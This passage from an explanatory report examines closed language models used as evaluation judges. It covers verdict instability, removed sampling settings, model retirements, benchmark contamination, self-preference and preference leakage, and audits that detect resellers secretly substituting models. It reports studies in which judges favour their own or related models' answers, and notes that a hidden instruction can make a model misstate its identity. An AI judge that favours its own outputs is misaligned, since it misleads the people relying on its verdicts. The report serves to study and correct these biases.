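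However, a judge's verdicts can change even when its accuracy does not. The test compares the number of verdicts that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. If a new release corrected 40 wrong verdicts and reversed 40 right ones, accuracy would stay the same although 80 verdicts had changed. Pairwise comparisons also cannot show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient, because it gives no scores.

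The same study tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models in sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, but fell from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, a broader set, so whether an upgrade helps can depend on the task.

### Judges from different providers

A team without human ratings may check its results by repeating the evaluation with another company's judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this check on 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2025, where visitors had each picked a winner between two of nine models. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran five closed judges, including GPT-6 Luna, which is newer than the GPT-5.6 Luna in the *DSArena* study.

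The votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of models. The last column gives the number of these pairs for which the judge also found a clear winner, and how often that was the same model.

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Same winner as the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
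| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

The kappas are low partly because the votes contained no ties, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. Two of the cheaper judges agreed most with the voters, which may only mean that their preferences are similar. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so Han and Kim cannot tell whether the model or that setting caused its poor result.

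A second judge helped only when one of the two was bad. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 winners, including the one that contradicted the votes, so comparing them did not reveal that error. Haiku and Luna agreed on only eight winners, seven of them right. A team could infer from so much disagreement that at least one judge was unreliable, but could not tell which without human votes. More verdicts from the same judge would not help much either. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna did not reliably reproduce the human result for 16 of the 23 pairs.

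Other studies found that conclusions can depend on the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested 15 expected results between pairs of models. Its main judge reproduced 12, but only 8 held under every judge. Of the other 7, 2 failed because judges gave contradictory results when run again. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace tasks, found that capable judges ranked strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but positions in the middle changed most between judges.

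Changing the judge can also change the size of a lead without changing the winner. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) compared memory systems for AI agents and had two OpenAI models re-grade 500 stored answers. On one measure, the same system won under both judges, by 16.2 points with GPT-5 and 4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini, but the runner-up differed.

The choice of judge mattered less in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which used judges to predict how capable new models were. The candidate judges were the three strongest reference models from the previous half-year. In pairwise comparisons, replacing one with another changed the squared prediction error by a median of 0.30, while the gap between pairwise comparison and direct scoring was 0.78. This fits what Zheng and colleagues expected in 2023, that pairwise verdicts would change less than absolute scores when the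 judge was replaced. But Han and Kim's judges also made pairwise comparisons, and their rankings varied from close to the human ranking to almost unrelated to it.

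## What users can set, and when providers withdraw a model

A team that wants comparable scores has to keep using the same judge in the same way. With a closed judge, that depends on which settings the provider accepts and how long it keeps the model available. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly reject the settings that researchers relied on to make verdicts repeatable, and the companies are retiring the older models that still accept them.

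### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a dated version of a hosted model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that the provider says it will not change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at any model it chooses. OpenAI, for example, routes the name gpt-5.6 to its model GPT-5.6 Sol. An alias suits a chatbot whose owner wants the latest version, but a judge called by an alias can change halfway through a study.

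A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, claude-opus-4-5 is an alias for the dated model claude-opus-4-5-20251101, while Claude Opus 4.6 and later models have no date in their names. The judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran under aliases, but the version the service reported stayed the same throughout. Recording that version is an easy precaution, although it would not reveal a change in the hardware or software that runs the model.

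### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a score, z, for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose a judge is about to write "A" or "B" as its verdict, and A's score is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes A 73% of the time, so two runs disagree in 39% of cases (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). At 0.5, it writes A 88% of the time. The formula is undefined at 0, but providers take that setting to mean that the model should always choose the most probable token.

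Two related settings limit which tokens the model can choose. With top_k, it chooses among the k most probable tokens, so a top_k of 1 should have the same effect as a temperature of 0. With top_p, it chooses among the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A seed is the starting number for the random draws, so using the same seed twice should give the same verdict at any temperature if the probabilities are exactly the same both times.

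None of these settings makes a judge more accurate. At temperature 0, a judge outputs A every time, whether it gives A a slightly higher probability than B or a much higher one.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Even at temperature 0, a hosted model can give different verdicts on the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a server that handles many customers' requests together may not always use the same order. This can change the verdict when the model rates two answers almost equally. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of judges that assess safety, notes that such a flip may not be a fault, since the judge may just consider the two answers about equally safe.

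Judges differ widely in how often their verdicts flip. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran each judge ten times at temperature 0 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%.

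These flips often cancel out in a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same top models in all ten runs, but the two Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched models on Arena-Hard and found that 21.2% of the results for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The flips are therefore a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know which prompts a new version fails than for one who only wants an overall winner.

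Individual verdicts also matter in safety testing, where a fail can stop a release. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source testing tool from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider's default of 1 applied. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on a single borderline item reached about 50%, the level expected by chance.

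Tamba then made 690 calls to models from two providers under various settings. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but even with a top_k of 1, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. The sample is so small that a 95% confidence interval for two items in seven runs from about 4% to 71%. The result also applies only to borderline items, so it does not show what share of all verdicts would flip. The missing temperature setting is the more useful finding, because other teams can easily check their own code for it.

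### The removal of temperature settings

That fix no longer works on the newest models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already rejected any temperature, top_p or top_k other than the default. Anthropic then removed all three settings in the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, described in its *API versions*, and a request that includes any of them now returns an error on every model.

However, users choose the interface version in each request, and through earlier versions Anthropic still accepts the settings on models before Claude 4.7. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 also mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature. But Anthropic promises to keep Sonnet 4.6 only until 17 February 2027. Its promise for Haiku 4.5, by far the steadiest judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ended on 15 October 2026.

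According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users can set temperature and top_p only if they turn reasoning off, and some of the models do not let them turn it off.

Google withdrew settings such as temperature in stages. It first called them "no longer recommended", and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* explains that it had optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the defaults. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignored the settings. When the model is used as a judge, ignoring a setting is riskier than returning an error, because a script that asks for temperature 0 still runs and its author may believe the setting worked. For Gemini 4, Google tells users to remove the settings.

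| Judge | Can users set the temperature? | Can users turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No |
| Gemini 4 models | No | No, the lowest level is "low" |

Anthropic and Google suggest controlling the model through the prompt instead. Clearer rules may leave fewer borderline cases, but the model's judgments of the remaining ones still vary randomly.

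The other remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, but consistency improves slowly as runs are added. In the example where the judge writes A 73% of the time, the majority of five runs is A 88% of the time. Two such majorities would still disagree in 22% of cases, compared with 39% for single runs, and each majority takes five times as many calls as a single run. Gemini 4 no longer returns several answers to one request, so every repeat is a separate call.

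### Token probabilities

Some judging methods use the probabilities themselves, which providers usually return as logarithms called logprobs. The best-known example is G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023. They noticed that judges asked for a score from 1 to 5 tended to give the same whole number to many different texts. Their solution was to weight each possible score, s, by the probability that the judge would write it:

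score = Σ p(s) × s

Suppose a judge's most probable score for each of two summaries is 3. For the first, the probabilities are 50% for a 3, 40% for a 4 and 10% for a 5, so the weighted average is 3.6. For the second, they are 5% for a 2, 80% for a 3 and 15% for a 4, so the weighted average is 3.1. The method separates two summaries that would otherwise tie.

GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking it for 20 scores at a temperature of 1, which is less precise than reading the probabilities directly. With 20 scores for each summary, the difference of 0.5 in the example has a standard error of about 0.18, so a difference of 0.1 would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

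On the GPT-6 models, OpenAI lets users set temperature and get token probabilities only with reasoning off. Users therefore have to choose between G-Eval's finer scores, which use those probabilities, and a judge that works through a problem first. Returning the probabilities after reasoning might not help much, because the model has often already chosen a score in its reasoning and would give that number a probability close to 1.

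### Reasoning levels and output formats

Users can still choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic call the setting effort and Google calls it the thinking level.

The default reasoning level can change between models. Google sets it to medium for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon and to high for Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists medium as the default, down from high for Claude Opus 5. At the same level, Opus 5.5 also tends to reason more than Opus 5. A team that replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 without setting the level changes both the model and the amount of reasoning, and cannot tell which of them changed the scores.

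A judge can stop working when the options for controlling its output format change. *Pinned and Still Unstable* at first read verdicts from the judges' ordinary text, and about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies did not follow the format. The study then used a feature called forced tool use to make the Claude judges give each verdict in a fixed form. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests that force tool use, so the same code would return errors. Anthropic offers other ways to get a fixed format, but users have to rewrite the code and should check that the new format does not change the verdicts.

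### When a judge refuses

A provider's safety filters can also stop a judge from giving a verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 has filters for cybersecurity and biology. A judge that grades replies to dangerous questions may set off these filters because it has to read dangerous text, even though its task is to detect harm. Claude Opus 5.5 may also decline requests to write out its internal reasoning.

Refusals can bias the result because judges refuse some kinds of items more often than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the judge refuses to grade 40 of the harmful ones but grades every other reply correctly. If the team drops the refusals, it counts 60 harmful replies out of 960, or 6.3%, when the true share is 10%. Filling the gaps with random verdicts, as Bavaresco and colleagues did, would distort the result differently.

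Refusals are also easy to miss. Anthropic returns them with the same status code as a successful reply, so a script has to check a separate field to detect them. Users can have another model answer instead, but that second judge then grades the most sensitive items, possibly more harshly or more leniently than the first. It seems safer to count refusals separately and have people grade those items. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often current closed judges refuse, so teams would have to measure this on their own material.

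### How much notice providers give

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Users of Claude Opus 3 got about six months, but Anthropic has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. *Pinned and Still Unstable*, which came out in September 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of its judges. That model stopped working on Anthropic's own service on 30 November. Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a judge may last longer on one platform than on another.

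Sixty days is a short time for research. If reviewers ask for another experiment four months after submission, the provider may already have withdrawn the judge model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* could not include a planned comparison because the platform withdrew an older Gemini Pro version during the study.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. Specialised versions get three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-5 got the full six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the shorter notice.

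After a provider withdraws a model, users may also be unable to find default settings they didn't record. In a forum post, *Need default temperature/top_p/top_k values for gemini-pro-vision model*, a researcher trying to reproduce earlier experiments asked other users for the model's defaults, because Google had withdrawn it and the researcher could no longer look them up.

### Benchmarks that have lost their judges

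Four widely used benchmarks each name a particular OpenAI model as judge. OpenAI has shut down the judges for three of them and will shut down the fourth judge in January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* and later schedule.

| Benchmark | Original judge | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4, early 2023 | 26 March 2026 (gpt-4-0314) and 23 October 2026 (gpt-4-0613) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March or 23 October 2026 |
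| Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March or 23 October 2026 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 (gpt-4.1-2025-04-14) | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI gives two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview. An August 2026 copy of its records lists the model among those shut down on 26 March and again among those due to shut down on 23 October. Both dates have passed, so the discrepancy matters only when checking whether a result from the months in between could have come from that model.

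AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard had both used a preview model as the judge, and OpenAI may retire preview models at two weeks' notice. Both benchmarks also compare every new system with stored answers from an older OpenAI model. Losing the judge does more harm than losing the older model, because new systems then need a different judge, whereas anyone can keep the older model's answers.

OpenAI's recommended replacements have not lasted long either. OpenAI suggested replacing gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-1106-preview with GPT-5 or GPT-4.1. A team that followed this advice in March 2026 has to switch again by December or January.

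OpenAI now suggests GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for GPT-4.1. This general recommendation may suit many products, but Luna agreed poorly with human votes when Han and Kim ran it with reasoning off. Users can control its temperature only in that mode. Anyone who uses Luna for HealthBench should first compare it with GPT-4.1 on the same replies, which is possible only until 14 January.

### Fine-tuned judges and hosted evaluations

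Some teams fine-tune a closed judge, training it further on their own human ratings. The provider keeps the resulting model and withdraws it along with the model it was built on, so a judge fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027.

OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will lose the ability to start new training on 6 January 2027. After that date, a team whose fine-tuned judge is withdrawn will not be able to train a successor this way. Google still offers fine-tuning, but users cannot transfer a tuned model to a newer Gemini and have to train again. In either case, the human ratings remain useful if the team has kept its own copy.

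OpenAI has also closed Evals, its hosted service for running evaluations with AI judges. It announced the closure on 3 June 2026, made existing evaluations read-only on 31 October and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. It directs users to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. OpenAI's service for storing reusable prompts had the same shutdown date, so teams that kept their judging instructions there had to copy them elsewhere too.

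### Why providers retire models, and what they keep

OpenAI says that it retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones, and it also cited declining use for some GPT-4 versions. Anthropic's main reason is capacity. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

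Anthropic acknowledges that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights of its models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until it does, outside researchers still cannot repeat an experiment that used a withdrawn model, because only Anthropic can run it.

Anthropic has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, through its programming interface. It says it intends to grant these requests liberally, but it has not promised the same for other models. OpenAI's customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to negotiate this with its sales team.

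## Unknown training data and unverifiable models

Outsiders cannot see what data a provider used to train a closed judge, which kinds of answers later training led it to favor, or which model and software handled a particular call. A judge trained on a benchmark's data can look better on that benchmark than it is, and a judge can give higher scores to systems that write the way it does. If a call reaches a different model from the one requested, the verdict comes from a judge the researcher did not choose.

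### Benchmarks in the training data

A benchmark contaminates a model when it ends up in the model's training data. A judge that has memorised the correct answers in JudgeBench will do well on those 350 pairs but may do worse on new questions. A judge that has memorised the human votes in MT-Bench can repeat some of them, so it will agree with people less often on new answers.

GPT-4 came out before Zheng and colleagues published the MT-Bench votes, so its 85% agreement cannot come from having learned them in training. Later models could have learned from the votes, but the leading judges probably did not rely on them much. Memorising the majority verdicts could have raised their agreement to about 90%, yet the best closed judges of 2026 did no better than GPT-4. A high score on JudgeBench does not rule out memorisation, because a judge can achieve it by reasoning well, by remembering the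 labels or both.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several tests for contamination. One searches the training data for the test items, which is impossible when the data are secret. Another, like Sunkavalli's test with the essays, asks the model to continue an item, but it also gives the model the benchmark's name. If the name makes the continuation match the real text much better, the model has probably seen the item. A third asks the same question many times and checks whether the answers are suspiciously similar, as they would be if the model were reciting.

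A long word-for-word match is strong evidence of contamination, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it. A model may have learned from a text it cannot recite, as Sunkavalli acknowledged, or its provider may have trained it not to reproduce its sources. The training data may also contain a translation of the benchmark, which the usual probes can miss, as Li and colleagues note. A model that cannot continue the text of a question may still have learned which answer people voted for.

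Suppose a probe detects 30% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If a judge has an even chance of being contaminated before the test, a negative result lowers that chance only to 42%:

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

Testing the judge on human ratings collected after its release avoids the risk that it was trained on them, provided that the ratings stay private. Most open-weight judges need the same precaution.

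### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers, a tendency called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, and all three favoured their own.

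The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 picked its own summary out of a pair 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. In another experiment, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own on one collection of articles, but the swap made no clear difference on the other.

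A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the usual win rates cannot separate quality from bias. If GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2, a fair judge will choose GPT-4's summaries most of the time, even if the judge is GPT-4 itself.

### Separating self-preference from mistakes

One way to separate them is to look only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse. But a judge that could not answer a question correctly may also fail to recognise the better answer, so it might choose any other wrong answer about as often as its own.

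Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and compared both with the same better answer. Self-preference is then

excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer)

The table shows some of their results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

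| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (first collection) | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (second collection) | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |

GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own, so with the control there is no sign of self-preference in the task Panickssery and colleagues had used. But this result covers only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which ones were inferior. If GPT-5 has similar preferences to GPT-4, it may have marked only GPT-4's most obvious failures as inferior, which GPT-4 would then have rejected easily.

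Roytburg and colleagues conclude that, on average across the study, the control accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The average appears to include experiments in which the reduction exceeded 100% because the judge favoured the other model's answer. Counting those as zero bias would raise the remainder to about 15%. Judges also differed widely, and Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third of its apparent bias on MMLU. Larger models tended to keep more of it, which is a concern for closed judges, but the study's main results include few closed models.

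### Self-preference with strict criteria

Clear criteria do not remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on requirements that a computer program can check. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge had to decide whether each model's code would pass particular tests. Pombal and colleagues then compared how often the judge wrongly passed its own failures and those of unrelated models:

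ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. At a ratio of 20, a judge that wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures would wrongly pass 20% of its own. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it seems, because its verdicts were right 97% of the time.

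GPT-5 also writes better code than most of the other models, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to 0 in the easiest group.

Shared mistakes could explain much of this. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it the same way when judging, without favouring the code for being its own. Either way, a developer who uses GPT-5 to check GPT-5's code will miss the errors that GPT-5 is most likely to make. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but the estimate was too uncertain to show bias.

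Pombal and colleagues also tested the judges on the medical benchmark HealthBench, using the majority verdict of five models as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's overall severity, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 too high by 2.0, so it gained 2.6 points on Claude. With Claude as the judge, GPT-5 gained 0.4 points on Claude. GPT-5 scored OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 1.5 points too low, so it did not favour every OpenAI model.

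These figures depend on the five reference models being right, and no physicians checked them. Claude was one of the five, which probably makes its bias look smaller.

Using several judges from different companies reduced self-preference on IFEval without removing it. Dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed also helped.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a model that learned from the judge's answers, even if the judge did not write the answer being graded. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. Developers often train small models on text written by larger ones, and the small models pick up the larger models' style.

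To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, so that each "student" had one teacher. The teachers then judged pairs of students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

For teachers A and B, let W_AB be the win rate that judge B gives A's student, and let M_A be the average win rate that the two judges give A's student. The leakage score is

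½ × [(W_AA − M_A) / M_A + (W_BB − M_B) / M_B]

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate, while Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above average, so the leakage score is 20%. A real difference in quality would mostly cancel out, because both judges grade the same answers.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
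|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the average win rate is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that each student wins about 62% of the time under its own judge and about 38% under the other judge. All the large scores involve Gemini, but the score can't show whether Gemini favoured its students most strongly or whether GPT-4o and Llama judge so similarly that neither favoured its own student over the other's.

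Leakage fell as the teacher and judge became less closely related. For Mistral models trained on text from GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score dropped from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 2.8% when they were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score rose with the share of training text that came from the teacher, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

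The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' answers, identifying them about as well as chance. But a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic cues cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

To avoid leakage, a team needs to know which models helped train the judge and the system under test. Providers of closed models rarely disclose this, so choosing a judge from another company only partly protects against leakage. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) keeps its judges separate and calls its method "leakage-free", but acknowledges that the term does not cover the models' original training data.

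A more direct check is to have people rate some of each system's answers, then compare the judge's average error for each system. If the judge overrates one system by 5 points and another by 1, the first has a 4-point advantage, whatever the cause.

### Preferences set by the provider

Providers also train models to follow company policies, which may include avoiding certain topics. No standard exists for what a neutral model would say, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare a model with others. In one version of their method, an AI judge rates every model's answer for evasiveness and framing. The deviation on question i is

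d_i = score of the tested model − median score of the other models

If the tested model's deviations are significantly higher than those of the other models, it is unusual on that topic. Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested DeepSeek-R1 this way with 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. They included both DeepSeek's own service and a copy of the model on Amazon Bedrock, which can help separate what the model learned from what DeepSeek added to its service. Only companies that the provider has chosen could host such a copy of a closed model.

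The method cannot detect a preference that every provider has trained into its models. The judges that rated the answers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are also closed, so they could add their own preferences. A model that avoids a topic in its own answers may still grade other models' answers about it fairly, but checking this would require a separate test.

### Testing which model answered

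A company that sells access to a model can save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper one, such as a smaller model, an older version or a quantized copy, which stores the weights with less precision. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat detecting this substitution as a statistical test. The test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the returned text comes from the advertised model. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest company, and its power is how often it detects a dishonest one.

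Simple checks of which model is answering work badly. Asking a model for its name fails because a hidden instruction can make it give another name. Text classifiers can often tell different models apart, but when Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish a model from its quantized copy, they were right only about half the time. Another test compared large samples of text from the two, but its power fell to about 5%, the same as its intended false-alarm rate, when the quantized copy wrote only 20% of the answers.

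Honest companies can also return different text from the same model. Even when Cai and colleagues set the models to always pick the most probable token, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies across 100 requests. An audit therefore has to allow for harmless differences in software and settings.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit that makes this allowance. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each returned answer is:

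z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy assigns to it. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the copy's probabilities. An honest answer should score around 0. A different temperature shifts all the scores, so the auditor finds the temperature that best centres them around 0, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are too many, typically more than five to eight in 200, the audit reports a mismatch.

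The audit's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. To measure how often the audit detects substitution (its power), Mei and colleagues simulated companies that sent 10% of requests to a substitute model. The table shows the audit's power with 200 requests, for short answers of up to 30 tokens and long answers of up to 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
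|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The audit easily detects a substitute from another developer but can miss a switch to the previous version of the same model. That is a serious weakness for people who use judges, because the two Qwen versions differ in much the same way as a judge before and after a silent update.

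A mismatch does not prove that a provider substituted a different model either. One company openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the audit flagged the company in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. Its customers might still want to know about the mismatch, since extra instructions can change a judge's verdicts.

### Resellers of closed models

*API-TAIL* cannot audit GPT-6 or Claude, because the auditor needs the model's weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers from the provider's own interface as the reference, so it can audit resellers, which pass customers' requests on to closed models.

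Their method uses simple prompts, such as asking for a random choice from a list, because models have different habits when choosing. Suppose the provider's interface answers "7" in 600 of 1,000 trials and the reseller does so in 20 of 50. Counting every other answer together, the standard chi-squared test gives

χ² = (0.60 − 0.40)² / [0.59 × 0.41 × (1/1,000 + 1/50)] ≈ 7.9

where 0.59 is the share of "7" in all 1,050 answers. If the two services were the same, a difference this large would occur only about once in 200 tests. Miao and colleagues combine the results of five such prompts.

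The tests covered 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and compared each with the other 15. For the four models examined in most detail, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. These tests replaced the model on every request. A reseller that recognised the audit prompts could pass by sending only those to the real model.

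Resellers may serve a different model from the one they advertise. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) cite a study in which about 45.8% of unofficial services failed identity checks. One service that advertised GPT-5 appeared to be running the much smaller GLM-4-9B. But in their own audit, they found detectable differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between companies offering the same model. They attribute these differences to quantization and software, so a failed check does not always mean that a company used another model.

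These results concern resellers and other hosting companies. They are not evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google substitutes models on its own service.

### Checking the original provider

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can check for a closed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | Nothing, unless the provider runs it |
| Miao and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Answers from a service the auditor trusts | Whether a reseller matches the provider |
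| Secure hardware | The provider's cooperation | Which weights the provider ran |

When the original provider is under suspicion, outsiders have no independent copy of the model for comparison. They can save the service's answers to the audit prompts and repeat the test later, but this shows only whether the service has changed. A model might choose random numbers differently and still grade essays the same way, so re-scoring anchors is a more relevant test.

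A service can also change by accident. In September 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that technical faults had degraded some of Claude's answers. Occasional faults are hard for users to detect. If one affects 2% of calls, a check with 20 anchors has a 67% chance of missing it (0.98²⁰). A team that records the time of every call can at least repeat the affected verdicts if the provider later reports a problem.

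Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which software and weights a machine is running. In their test with a small open model, it reduced tokens per second by 15% for a single request but only 3% for 64 at once. The provider of a closed judge could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights and use the hardware to prove that each verdict came from them, while keeping the weights secret. Users would have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the provider would have to agree to take part. The proof also would not show what data the provider had used to train the judge.

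## What judging with a closed model costs

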